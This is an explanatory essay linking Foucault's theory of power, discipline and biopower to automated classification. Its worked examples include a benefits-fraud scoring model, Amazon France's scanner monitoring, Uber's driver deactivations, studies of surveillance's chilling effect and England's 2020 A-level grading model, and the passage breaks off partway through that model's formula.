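# Algorithmic governmentality and Foucault's theory of power in automated classification

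## Foucault's account of power and how a scoring system works

Algorithmic governmentality is a term from legal and political philosophy for governing people through automated collection and analysis of data, to anticipate and pre-empt what they do. The Belgian philosophers Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns introduced it around 2010. It connects the theory of power of Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French historian and philosopher, with automated classification. Automated classification uses statistical models to score, rank and sort people, as when a bank decides on a loan or a benefits office decides whose file to check.

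### Power according to Foucault

Foucault was Professor of the History of Systems of Thought at the Collège de France in Paris from his election in 1969 until his death. In *Michel Foucault*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oksala (2003) asks whether Foucault was a philosopher at all, since his books are mostly histories of medicine and the social sciences. He was also an activist and helped found a French group that campaigned on prisons.

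In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) proposed that power is an action upon the actions of others, and that it exists only while somebody exercises it. He opposed the view most people start with, in which a ruler has power, the subjects lack it, and the ruler uses it to forbid things and punish whoever does them anyway. He complained that the available theories covered only what makes power legitimate and what the state is, which does not help much in explaining a psychiatrist's power over a patient or a parent's over a child. He also distinguished power from violence, which works directly on a body. On this view, a slave in chains does not stand in a power relation to his master, because he has no courses of action left for the master to influence.

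Forbidding is only one thing power does, and an extreme one. People who exercise power also tempt others, make some courses of action easier and some harder, and give people abilities or wants they did not have before. Foucault developed this productive view of power in the 1970s, using the case of sex. He argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts, that talk about sex had multiplied in medicine, law and psychology, contrary to the common story that the Victorians had silenced the subject, and that people learned from this talk to think of themselves as having a particular sexuality. Foucault described a modern form of power that "categorizes the individual" and ties him to an identity that he and everyone else must recognize. Calling such power productive is not praise, because a category that people live by can constrain them more than a ban.

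Foucault argues that, at least in the study of human beings, power and knowledge depend on each other. This is a closer connection than in the proverb "knowledge is power", which treats one as a tool for getting the other. A hospital that keeps charts needs patients who turn up, lie still and answer questions, so it must already have some control over them. Doctors use the charts to work out averages and categories, which they then use to decide what to do with the next patient. This doesn't make the knowledge false, and the patient may well have the disease. But on Foucault's account, no one can first collect facts about people from a neutral position and only afterwards decide whether to use them for control.

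An apparatus (in French, *dispositif*) is a linked set of institutions, rules, devices and knowledge through which power works. Foucault used the example of a school, though he called it a "block". A school has a building with a certain layout, detailed regulations, lessons, questions and answers, marks, punishments and a hierarchy of staff. The head teacher did not invent these parts and could do little without them, and no one need have planned the whole. Because so much of the school's power depends on how the parts fit together, looking for it in a single part, such as the attendance law or the head's personal authority, misses most of it.

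Foucault calls the guiding of conduct "government". He used the word in its broad sixteenth-century sense, which covered the government of children, souls, families and the sick as well as states. To govern is "to structure the possible field of action of others". The French verb *conduire* suited him because it can describe both leading other people and conducting oneself, and government shapes how people conduct themselves by leading them.

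In *Security, Territory, Population*, his 1978 lectures, Foucault said his real subject was the history of "governmentality", a word he gave three meanings. The first is the set of institutions, procedures, calculations and tactics that allow a kind of power whose target is the population, whose main form of knowledge is political economy, and whose technical means are what he called apparatuses of security. The second is the long Western tendency for this kind of power to prevail over older kinds. The third is the result of the process that turned the medieval state, which dispensed justice, into an administrative one. Later writers mostly use the word in a looser sense that owes more to the 1982 essay, to mean the ways of thinking and the techniques by which states and others guide people's conduct.

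The word "statistics" first meant the science of the state. According to Foucault, statistics showed in the eighteenth century that a population has regularities of its own, such as death and accident rates, which nobody could find by looking at one family at a time. Officials who know these rates can try to change them, and he noted that they may do so without the people concerned knowing.

One could object that under a definition this wide, everything becomes power, including a doctor's advice, an advertisement, or a road sign. Foucault largely accepted this. He wrote that to live in society is to act on what others can do, and that a society without power relations is an abstraction, though it does not follow that any particular relation is necessary. Calling a scoring system an exercise of power therefore tells us very little. We still have to ask which differences between people let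 some of them act on others, what they are trying to achieve, and how they go about it.

### Leprosy, plague and smallpox

Foucault distinguished three mechanisms of power and illustrated each with a disease. Medieval authorities responded to leprosy with laws and religious rituals that separated lepers from everyone else and shut them out. This is sovereign power, which forbids, takes and punishes through law and force. During plagues in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, officials divided towns into a grid, told residents when they could go out and what to eat, and made them appear before inspectors. This is discipline, which trains individuals by observing them, examining them and ranking them against a norm. In the eighteenth century, authorities dealing with smallpox asked how many people caught it, at what age, how many died, and what risk inoculation carried. Foucault called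 this mechanism security. It targets the rate of an event in a whole population.

Foucault described sovereignty, discipline and governmental management as a triangle in which the dominant side changes. In one lecture he warned twice against reading sovereignty, discipline and security as three successive ages, because security needs the other two. A state that wants to manage the crime rate ends up passing more laws and putting more people under surveillance.

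### How a scoring system works

Suppose a benefits office wants to find fraud among 10,000 claimants but cannot investigate them all. It starts with files on earlier claimants and what investigators concluded about them. Someone chooses a target variable from these records, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the target is "an investigator recorded fraud", which is not the same as fraud. If past investigators concentrated on one district, the records will show fraud mostly there.

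Next come the features, the facts about each claimant that go into the model. Let there be three: the claimant moved house in the past year, declared some income late, or shares a bank account with another claimant. The model is a formula that turns features into a score. A computer fits it to the past records by adjusting the weight of each feature until the scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as the formula allows. One common formula, logistic regression, adds the weights up to a sum *z* and converts the sum into a probability:

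score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose *z* starts at −5, and moving house adds 1.2, declaring income late adds 0.9 and sharing an account adds 1.6. A claimant with none of these traits scores 0.7%. One who moved and declared income late has a *z* of −2.9 and scores 5.2%. One with all three traits has a *z* of −1.3 and scores 21%. Many systems in use follow the same sequence with far more features and formulas too long to write on one line.

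A score has no effect until the office sets a threshold and attaches an action to it. If the threshold is 5% and the action is an investigation, during which the office withholds payment, any two of the three traits are enough to put a claimant over the threshold, but one is not. The office will therefore investigate the woman who moved and declared late, although the model estimates her chance of fraud at about one in nineteen.

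Now suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claimants have committed fraud, and that the threshold flags 1,000 people and catches 120 of the 200. The rest is subtraction and division:

- 1,000 − 120 = 880 people whom the system flags wrongly, and 200 − 120 = 80 frauds that it misses.
- Precision, the share of flagged people who have committed fraud, is 120 / 1,000 = 12%.
- The hit rate, the share of fraudulent claimants whom the system flags, is 120 / 200 = 60%.
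- The false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom the system flags, is 880 / 9,800, or roughly 9%.

An official could defend the system by citing its 9% false positive rate, and a claimant could attack it by citing its 12% precision. Both figures are correct. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small share of them is many people. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants had committed fraud, and the hit rate and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would rise to about 43% with no change to the model. A precision of 12% is still useful to the office, since picking files at random would find only two frauds in a hundred investigations.

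Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another:

| Threshold | Flagged | Frauds caught | Wrongly flagged | Frauds missed | Precision | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 64 | 236 | 136 | 21% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 80 | 12% | 60% | 9% |
| 1% | 2,500 | 150 | 2,350 | 50 | 6% | 75% | 24% |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% takes 700 more investigations and catches 56 more frauds, or one for every 12 to 13 investigations. Lowering it again to 1% takes another 1,500 investigations and catches 30 more frauds, or one for every 50. The model cannot determine whether that is worth it, because the answer depends on what a fraud costs, what an investigation costs, and whether anyone considers the 2,350 honest people who have to wait for their money.

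Foucault described this kind of reasoning in 1978, using theft as his example. A state can forbid theft and hang the thief. It can add surveillance beforehand and correction afterwards. It can also ask how much theft to expect, what theft and its repression cost, and whether to tolerate a little more theft or a little more repression, so as to keep theft within acceptable limits around an optimal average. The benefits office reasons in this third way when it sets its threshold. But the law against fraud is still in force, and the investigator who calls a claimant in and goes through her bank statements works much as the plague inspectors did, so all three mechanisms can apply to one case within a month.

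The example is unrealistic in assuming that somebody knows there are 200 frauds. A real office learns the truth, at best, about the people it investigates. The 80 frauds it misses are recorded as honest claimants, and next year's model is trained on those records. To estimate its hit rate, the office would have to investigate a random sample of the people it did not flag. Power and knowledge are literally tied here, because what the office can know about its claimants depends on which of them it has already acted on.

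### Gandy and the panoptic sort

The American communication scholar Oscar Gandy brought the two subjects together early, in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993). The title alludes to Foucault's model of discipline, the Panopticon, a prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard in a central tower could look into any cell at any moment. In an Annenberg School for Communication piece also titled *The Panoptic Sort*, Gandy told an interviewer that scholars had associated surveillance with governments and that he wanted to draw attention to private corporations.

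Gandy used the term "panoptic sort" for the collection, processing and sharing of information that people generate in daily life as citizens, employees and consumers, when organisations use it to control those people's access to goods and services. *Panoptic sorting…with a twist of lime* (Zimmer, 2006) quotes the definition in full. *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort* (Crawford, 2022) lists the sort's core processes as identification, classification and assessment. These fit the benefits office fairly well. It has to identify the claimant, group her with others who share her traits, and estimate what she is likely to cost. Gandy insisted that "there are no objective standards" for this, because classification always includes an assessment, even if nobody states it. In the example, somebody made that assessment twice, when choosing recorded fraud as the target and when settling on 5%.

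Gandy wrote that the panoptic sort is antidemocratic and beyond reform, since it "can serve no purpose other than that for which it was designed". This is hard to reconcile with Foucault's history of the prison, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how techniques that people developed for different and often innocuous purposes came together into a system of control. If techniques can become part of a system of control without being designed for it, it is not obvious why they could never serve other purposes later. A benefits office might use much the same model to find people who fail to claim money they are legally entitled to. But it would still be sorting them, which may be enough to support Gandy's objection.

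David Lyon extended Gandy's idea from individuals to society at large under the name "social sorting", and Nakamura (2022), in *The Panoptic Sort (2nd ed.)*, credits Gandy's book with creating the field of surveillance studies. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* discusses the archival work of the philosopher Koopman, who looked before computers to the birth certificate, the first document to link a person to data points such as race, sex and parents' occupation.

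Gandy also said in the interview that many of the threats people now face come from belonging to groups that algorithms have identified and that they are largely unaware of. This fits Bentham's prison badly, since the prisoners there behave because they know that someone may be watching. A claimant who has never heard of the group "moved house and declared late" cannot change her behavior in response to it. Rouvroy and Berns had such cases in mind when they proposed the term "algorithmic governmentality".

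## Discipline: observation, the norm and the examination

Foucault described discipline most fully in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of how France and other European states stopped torturing criminals in public and began to imprison them. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) summarises his argument that public executions had become risky for the rulers who staged them, because spectators came to sympathise with the condemned and resent the executioner and the king. Foucault offered this account in place of the usual explanation, that reformers made punishment more humane. Prisons avoided the risk by punishing more mildly and out of sight, and they tried to train prisoners into habits that would make further force unnecessary. Schools, hospitals and factories trained people in much the same way, and Foucault asked what techniques they shared.

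### The three instruments

Foucault named three instruments of discipline. The first, *hierarchical observation*, is the arrangement of rooms and staff so that a few people can watch many and are themselves watched by others. In a Paris military school he discussed, the pupils slept in a row of small rooms with windows onto the corridor, and officers had their quarters at intervals along it. In factories, foremen watched the workers on the owner's behalf. The officer or foreman does not have to be especially vigilant or frightening, because control depends largely on the layout and the chain of command.

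*Normalizing judgement* deals with matters too small for the law, such as lateness, inattention, untidiness and answering back. A court decides whether someone broke a law, whereas a teacher marking a dictation measures how far each pupil's copy is from perfect, so even pupils who have done nothing wrong get a place on the scale. The teacher ranks pupils by their distance from the norm and corrects those who fall short, typically by making them repeat the exercise. Those who do not improve may eventually have to leave. Rewards are part of the same system. The military school sorted its pupils into classes with different epaulettes, silver for the best and brown wool for the bad, and pupils could move up or down. In this system, somebody sets the standard first and then fits people to it. Foucault later called this normation, to distinguish it from the use of norms derived from statistics.

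The *examination* combines observation with judgement. In a school test, a doctor's round or a military inspection, the person has to appear and show what he can do or what is wrong with him, and the examiner writes down the result. Foucault stressed the importance of this written record. Chroniclers had long recorded the lives of kings and heroes, but now clerks began to record those of pupils, patients and prisoners. The file turns each of them into a case, someone officials can describe, compare with other people and with his own past, and treat accordingly.

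### How the panopticon works

In Bentham's prison, the cells form a ring around a central tower. Each cell has one window facing outwards and another facing the tower, so that light from behind shows the prisoner in outline. The tower has blinds and partitions, so the prisoner cannot tell whether anyone is inside.

If a guard looks into 100 cells one at a time, he watches each prisoner for about 14 minutes a day. If the prisoners could see his face, they could behave well for those 14 minutes and do as they liked for the rest of the day. Since they cannot, they have to assume that he may be watching at any minute. As Gamez (2023) puts it in *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self*, what matters is that people always could be under surveillance, not that they always are. The tower would still have its effect if the guard went home, at least until the prisoners found out. A hidden camera that recorded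 them all day would not have this effect, because prisoners who did not know about it would have no reason to change their behavior.

Foucault thought that the prisoner takes over the guard's role and ends up supervising himself out of habit rather than calculation. This is a stronger claim than plain deterrence, in which the prisoner weighs what he gains by breaking a rule against the punishment multiplied by the chance that the guard is looking. Since that chance is only one in a hundred, a mild punishment should not deter him from much. Foucault's claim is about psychology, so it needs evidence about how people behave when they learn that someone may be watching, which the plan of a building cannot provide.

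Foucault also observed that it hardly matters who sits in the tower, since the director's family, friends or servants could take his place. The building limits how many people one tower can supervise, and Grimm puts the maximum at perhaps 500 cells. Computers remove that limit, which is one reason writers on surveillance return to the panopticon so often.

### What makes a system disciplinary

Foucault did not leave a checklist, but one can work out what discipline requires by removing its parts in turn. Someone who does not know what the norm is may be frightened, but he cannot conform to it. Someone who does not know about the tower has no reason to supervise himself. Without individual records, the staff cannot tell whether a particular person is improving. If they keep records and never act on them, they have measured him and left him as he was. A disciplinary system therefore has to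 meet four conditions:

- The person knows the norm, at least roughly.
- The person knows that somebody may be observing.
- Somebody keeps records on that person individually.
- Somebody uses the records to correct the person's conduct.

The imaginary benefits office meets only the condition about records when it calculates its scores. The claimant does not know which traits count against her, and the office is not trying to stop her from moving house. The office starts to discipline her once an investigator calls her in and tells her to declare her income on time. A system can also meet the conditions to different degrees, and real systems often meet them for some people and not for others.

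### Amazon's warehouses in France

Amazon France Logistique manages Amazon's large warehouses in France and gives each warehouse worker a scanner. On 27 December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), every scan produced a record, and the company used the records to calculate indicators of each employee's quality of work, productivity and inactivity. The CNIL ruled that three of these indicators were illegal.

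An indicator named "Stow Machine Gun" registered an error when an employee shelving goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the reasoning that people who scan so fast are more likely to make mistakes. The "idle time" indicator flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more. According to the CNIL, "latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* describes it as covering only the time immediately before and after scheduled breaks. Both descriptions would include an employee who came back from lunch four minutes late, but only the CNIL's would include one who went to the toilet in the middle of the morning.

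Managers used the data in real time to find employees who needed help, which the company called coaching, and to move people between tasks. Over longer periods they used it to plan work, assess employees every week and decide who needed training. The company kept all the data and indicators on both permanent and temporary staff for 31 days.

The CNIL accepted that a business like Amazon's could justify using scanners and monitoring work closely. It objected that the system measured interruptions so precisely that employees might have to justify every one of them. It also found that supervisors who already had real-time data did not also need a month of detailed data, and that weekly figures for each employee would be enough for assessment and training.

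Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), the court found all three indicators lawful because they went no further than the company's legitimate interests required and did not excessively affect employees' privacy or their health and safety at work. But it agreed with the CNIL that keeping every indicator for 31 days, whatever the purpose, was unlawful. In PPC Land's account, the court reasoned that the 1.25-second indicator was used to find errors and did not require anyone to work at a particular speed, and that the idle-time indicator did not interfere with legally guaranteed breaks.

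Of the four conditions, the system clearly meets the one about individual records. Coaching, retraining and weekly assessment are correction in almost exactly Foucault's sense, like making a pupil write a dictation again.

Whether workers know the norm is less certain. The thresholds are precise, and an employee who has had to explain an eleven-minute gap knows there is a norm even if nobody has told her the number. But the CNIL found that until April 2020 the company did not make sure temporary workers received its privacy policy before it began collecting their data. Some of them may not have known what the scanner recorded, and to that extent it could not discipline them.

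A guard in Bentham's tower can look at only one cell at a time, whereas the scanners record every employee's scans. Supervisors' attention is still limited, however. An employee can be sure that an eight-minute pause is in the file, but she does not know whether anyone will look at it, and because the data are kept for 31 days, that uncertainty lasts a month. The retention period may therefore matter more for discipline than the indicators over which the CNIL and the court disagreed. If supervisors had only a weekly total, they could no longer ask her about a single pause.

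None of this settles the legal dispute, because the court asked whether the monitoring was proportionate to a legitimate interest, and a lawful indicator can still be disciplinary. Foremen supervised workers long before scanners were introduced, but when the CNIL set the fine, it said that Amazon's monitoring differed in scale, because it was exhaustive and permanent and put several thousand people under continuous pressure. mind's *Italy* reports that the Italian regulator ordered Amazon to stop a similar practice, the profiling of the 1,800 employees at one site in Lazio.

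### Ratings on ride-hailing and delivery platforms

On a ride-hailing platform, passengers do much of the observing. Any of them may leave a bad rating, and the driver doesn't know which one will, so he has a reason to be pleasant to all of them. Foucault remarked that even the director's servants could operate the Panopticon. Passengers likewise need no training to observe the driver, and they usually don't think of themselves as supervisors.

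The norm is stricter than passengers tend to realise. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a study of Uber drivers in the United States, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark (2016) reported that drivers risked losing access to the app if their average rating fell below about 4.6 stars out of five. A driver's average falls to 4.6 if 10% of passengers give one star and the rest give five. It also falls to 4.6 if 40% give four stars and the rest give five, so a passenger who gives four stars as a good mark is pushing the driver towards deactivation.

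In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* reports that the case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

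The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud or whose ratings had fallen below a threshold. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) describes a temporary deactivation at the first flag and a permanent one if the low ratings persisted, with no human involved. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. It also told reporters that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The company has appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

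The figure of 126 may well matter to whether the fine is proportionate, but it is weak evidence that ratings have little power over drivers, because discipline that works well needs few punishments. The relevant number would be how many drivers changed how they worked to avoid punishment.

The deactivations fit discipline less well. The automated fraud checks looked for needless detours and for drivers who accepted trips without intending to complete them. A temporary block can correct a driver only if he learns what he should do differently, but according to IO+, drivers often lost their income without an explanation. Grimm argues that such punishments are less like the prison than the penal colony, to which France shipped convicts who mostly never came back. This seems right for drivers who have lost their accounts, but those who still have one and watch their average every evening are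 under discipline in the ordinary sense.

Workers also study the rules, and some learn to get round them. For *Working with Machines* (2015), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States. One wanted a break without losing an hourly bonus that depended on being available, so he parked among other drivers' cars, where the app was unlikely to assign him a ride. In 2020 Spencer Soper of Bloomberg reported that Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging smartphones in trees close to the pick-up points, apparently because the system offered orders to the nearest phone.

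These drivers had worked out a rule that nobody had explained to them, then technically complied with it without doing what the company wanted. Foucault's prisoner cannot do this, because the guard can see him directly. A platform records a driver's location, acceptance rate and star rating, all of which can fail to reflect what the driver actually does. This makes evasion possible, but it can also create more work, as when a driver buys bottled water for his passengers to protect his average rating.

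The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, limits how platforms may use automated systems to monitor workers and make decisions about them. Platforms must tell workers which systems they use for this and the main criteria those systems apply, including ratings. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review. The directive also makes it easier for workers to establish that they are employees. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026, and IO+ reported in late August 2026 that they were still doing so.

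On Foucault's account, the transparency rules supply one of the conditions of discipline, a known norm. A driver who learns the criteria can contest a decision, but he can also conform to the criteria much more accurately than before. Transparency is therefore unlikely to free workers from the norm. This is hardly a reason to withhold the criteria, since drivers could then lose their income to a rule they had never heard of.

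### Bucher's objection: the threat of invisibility

Taina Bucher, a media scholar, argued in *Want to be on the top?* (2012) that social media turn the panopticon around. Her case was Facebook's news feed, which at the time ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank. Facebook called each interaction with a post, such as a comment or a like, an edge, and added up a product of three numbers for all of them:

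score = Σ (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity measures how close the viewer is to the person behind the interaction, weight depends on the type of interaction, and time decay lowers the value of older interactions. Posts with low scores may never appear in the feeds of the author's friends. Foucault's prisoner wants to escape the guard's notice, but Bucher's Facebook user fears that nobody will see her, so she posts, comments and likes to remain visible. The objection is that a theory built on the fear of being watched has the incentive backwards if visibility is a reward that users compete for.

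But a user who is invisible to her friends can still be completely visible to Facebook. The company stores even the posts that no friend sees, along with the time she wrote them, and uses its records to determine whether her friends see her. Discipline also never relied on fear alone. The pupils with silver epaulettes presumably wanted everyone to notice them. Bucher still drew on Foucault, arguing that the feed trains people to take part and penalizes those who do not with invisibility. Her argument corrects the common picture of discipline as hostile watching, but keeps ranking, reward and correction as parts of discipline.

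Discipline requires people to know the norm, a condition that Facebook's feed has trouble meeting. Facebook described EdgeRank only in outline, and users had to guess the rest from how many likes they got. They may then supervise themselves by a norm they have partly invented, for instance by posting at an hour they wrongly believe to be favourable.

Content moderation, where a platform removes posts that break its rules, is closer to a textbook case of discipline. In October 2021 Grimm posted that he looked forward to seeing the heads of three oil companies face capital punishment. Within seconds Twitter's software removed the post and locked his account under a published rule against wishing harm on people. Twitter rejected one appeal and left another unanswered for three weeks. He then gave up and clicked a button that deleted the post and acknowledged the violation. The case involves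 a rule, a record, a correction and, in that acknowledgment, a small confession. This is one angry user's account of his own case, but the practice is common. Grimm calculates from the EU's transparency database that platforms reported 500 million moderation decisions a month in the second half of 2025, including more than 20 million account suspensions.

### Gamez's objection and the chilling effect

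Gamez questions whether data collection has a disciplinary effect. He is shocked by how little people worry about putting intimate and sometimes transgressive details online, even when they know that companies record them. If they behaved like Bentham's prisoners, they would be careful about what they reveal. He concludes that being observable does not moderate people's conduct as it might have under discipline, although he thinks that Foucault's concept of biopolitics still applies. He says that the observation is anecdotal. It also misses anything people decided to keep to themselves.

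Researchers have studied the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because they fear that someone is watching. In June 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed how extensively the agency monitored internet traffic. This was close to a natural experiment on the panopticon, because the NSA was already monitoring traffic but the public now learned that it might be watching them.

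Jon Penney, a legal scholar, used this in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He selected 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, based on keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and collected their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He then used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In its simplest form the model is:

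views = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − t₀)·D

Here *t* counts the months, *t₀* is June 2013, and *D* is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The coefficient *b* is the trend before June 2013, *c* is the sudden jump or drop in that month, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. Penney found a sudden drop of roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison, and the trend, which had been rising, began to fall.

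Penney's monthly totals do not show who stopped reading the articles or why. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to such articles shortly before the disclosures, in which case part of the drop was a return to normal. Penney compared the 48 articles with groups on less sensitive subjects, which helps to rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic but not a loss of interest in terrorism in particular. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked 282 Google search terms in eleven countries. They found that after June 2013 people searched less often for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Finding a drop in both data sets makes coincidence less likely, though both studies depend on the same event.

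An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of news coverage. In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the government might monitor what they did online, then asked how willing they would be to discuss US airstrikes on Facebook. The reminder mattered mainly for people who believed that most others disagreed with them, and among these for people who considered the surveillance justified. She measured what participants said they would do rather than what they did, so the size of the effect in ordinary life remains open. Still, the pattern is what Foucault's theory would predict, since the people who became less willing to speak were mainly those who saw their opinion as a departure from the norm and accepted that someone had the right to monitor them.

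The conditions for discipline explain why Gamez and Penney could both be right. Someone who reads about terrorist groups after June 2013 has a fairly clear idea of who might be watching and what they would find suspicious. Someone who posts about a drunken weekend knows vaguely that companies collect data, but no company has told her how people should spend their weekends, and none will question her about hers, so she has little reason to moderate her conduct. If she learned that her insurer or a future employer reads such posts, she would have a reason, and would probably delete a few of them.

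## Normalization and biopower: governing by distributions

Discipline depends on a norm that people know and can try to meet. Officials can also take a norm from statistics about a population and then try to change those statistics, and the people concerned may never hear of it. In his lecture of 25 January 1978, Foucault complained that people used the word "normalization" for almost everything, and he distinguished between these two ways of governing.

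### Normation and normalization

Discipline works through normation, which starts from a norm. An army, for example, has to decide the best way to load a rifle before it can distinguish normal soldiers, who can learn the drill, from abnormal ones, who can't.

Normalization in the strict sense starts from observation. Officials measure how often something happens in a population and in each of its groups, and they treat each frequency as normal for its group. Then they compare the groups and try to bring the worse figures closer to the better ones. They derive the norm from this comparison, so it changes as the figures change.

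Foucault had drawn a similar contrast between two French towns. In the seventeenth century, Cardinal Richelieu had a town built from scratch on a grid borrowed from the Roman military camp, with large blocks for residents and small ones for shops. The planners of eighteenth-century Nantes had to work with a river, overcrowded quarters and a floating population of beggars and thieves. They wanted wider streets to let in air and goods, though thieves would use the streets too. They hoped to keep theft and disease low but didn't expect to eliminate either.

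### The smallpox figures

Smallpox was Foucault's main example. Every newborn in the eighteenth century had a two in three chance of catching it, and he put the mortality rate for the whole population at 1 in 7.782. If he meant that smallpox eventually killed that share of everyone born, then about 19% of those who caught it died. If he meant deaths per case, smallpox killed about one person in twelve. London also had severe outbreaks, rarely more than five or six years apart.

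From 1720, doctors could inoculate people by deliberately giving them a mild case of smallpox to prevent a serious one later. Vaccination replaced inoculation after 1800. Both worked very reliably, though no medical theory of the time could explain why. Foucault thought statistics helped make them acceptable anyway, since anyone with the figures could compare the chance of dying from inoculation with the chance of dying from smallpox.

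Foucault traced four notions to these calculations. A *case* is one instance of the disease, counted as part of a distribution across the population. *Risk* is the probability that a person of a certain age, town or occupation will catch the disease or die of it. *Danger* is whatever raises the risk, which for smallpox included being under three or living in a town. A *crisis* is a sudden run of cases that produce further cases, until something stops it.

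Doctors found that children under three caught smallpox more easily than other people and had it more severely. They could see from the lower rate in the rest of the population that something could be done, without needing an ideal of the healthy infant. Suppose that smallpox kills 12% of a town's under-threes in a bad year and 4% of everyone else, and that under-threes are a tenth of the inhabitants. The town's overall rate is 4.8%. If inoculation brings the under-threes down to 4.8%, the overall rate falls to about 4.1%. The under-threes are then above average again, so the doctors have a new target without anyone having set it.

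This makes normalization look more neutral than it is. A curve shows that two groups differ, but somebody still has to decide which of them is better off. Foucault skipped this step when he called some distributions "more normal" than others, "or at any rate more favorable". The choice is hardly controversial for smallpox deaths, but it is for exam grades, which some pupils can get only if others do not.

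### Biopower

Foucault introduced biopower in the last part of *The History of Sexuality*, volume 1 (1976). The old sovereign had the right to take life or let live, which he exercised by having some subjects killed and mostly leaving the rest alone. Foucault argued that from the seventeenth century on, a different power developed around this right, the power to foster life or let it fail. In his lectures of the same year, he described this as a change from letting live to making live. A state that exercises this power counts births, drains marshes, inoculates children and is concerned with how long its workers live.

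Foucault's biopower has two poles. Discipline acts on the individual body, and what he called biopolitics governs the population's rates of birth, illness and death. He thought sex mattered so much to modern states because it belongs to both poles. Parents and doctors watched children for signs of masturbation, and officials watched the birth rate.

Foucault's use of "biopower" varied. In the book, discipline is one half of biopower. Collège de France's *Security, territory and population*, which summarises the 1978 lectures, describes biopower as a technology distinct from discipline, with the population as its object. Foucault opened the course by saying he had used the word "somewhat vaguely". The wider sense, which covers both discipline and the regulation of populations, is more useful here because "biopolitics" can then refer to the regulation of populations alone.

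The size of a population depends on the climate, trade, taxes, dowry customs, and whether mothers use wet nurses, so a king cannot command it to grow as he would command a soldier. Foucault remarked that a population told to grow may not even be able to. The king instead has to change something within his control that affects the birth rate. He can do this without knowing what each subject is doing, which is why Foucault, three years after his book on prisons, called the panopticon archaic, the oldest dream of the oldest sovereign.

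Making live can still involve accepting deaths. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated what France would gain from inoculation. According to a summary by the historian Anne-Marie Moulin, quoted by the editors of Foucault's lectures, inoculation would save several thousand people for society, and although it killed some children in the cradle, that was better than a disease that killed adults who had become useful. Bernoulli concluded that, leaving aside the individual's point of view, it would always be in the interest of princes to favour inoculation. The mathematician d'Alembert attacked the argument, partly because a healthy man may reasonably refuse to risk dying this month in exchange for a longer life on average. Both men's sums were correct, but they disagreed about whether the average was the right measure.

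### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that most English pupils take at 18, and universities use them to decide whom to admit. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Schools instead submitted a grade for each pupil. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes this grade as the school's best judgement of what the pupil would have got. Schools also had to rank their pupils in each subject from first to last.

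Teachers turned out to be generous. Their grades would have given 37.7% of entries an A or A*, the two highest grades, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ministers had told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep results close to those of earlier years as far as possible, so Ofqual designed a model to standardise them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets it out in full. The central formula is:

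Pₖⱼ = (1 − rⱼ)·cₖⱼ + rⱼ·(cₖⱼ + qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

which simplifies to

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ·(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

The letter *k* stands for a grade and *j* for a school. The other symbols all refer to one subject at that school:

- Pₖⱼ is the share of this year's pupils who should get grade *k* or higher.
- cₖⱼ is the share who got grade *k* or higher in recent years, which in Ofqual's example are 2017 to 2019.
- qₖⱼ is the share of this year's pupils who would get grade *k* or higher if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar results in their GCSEs, the exams at 16.
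- pₖⱼ is the same prediction for the school's earlier pupils.
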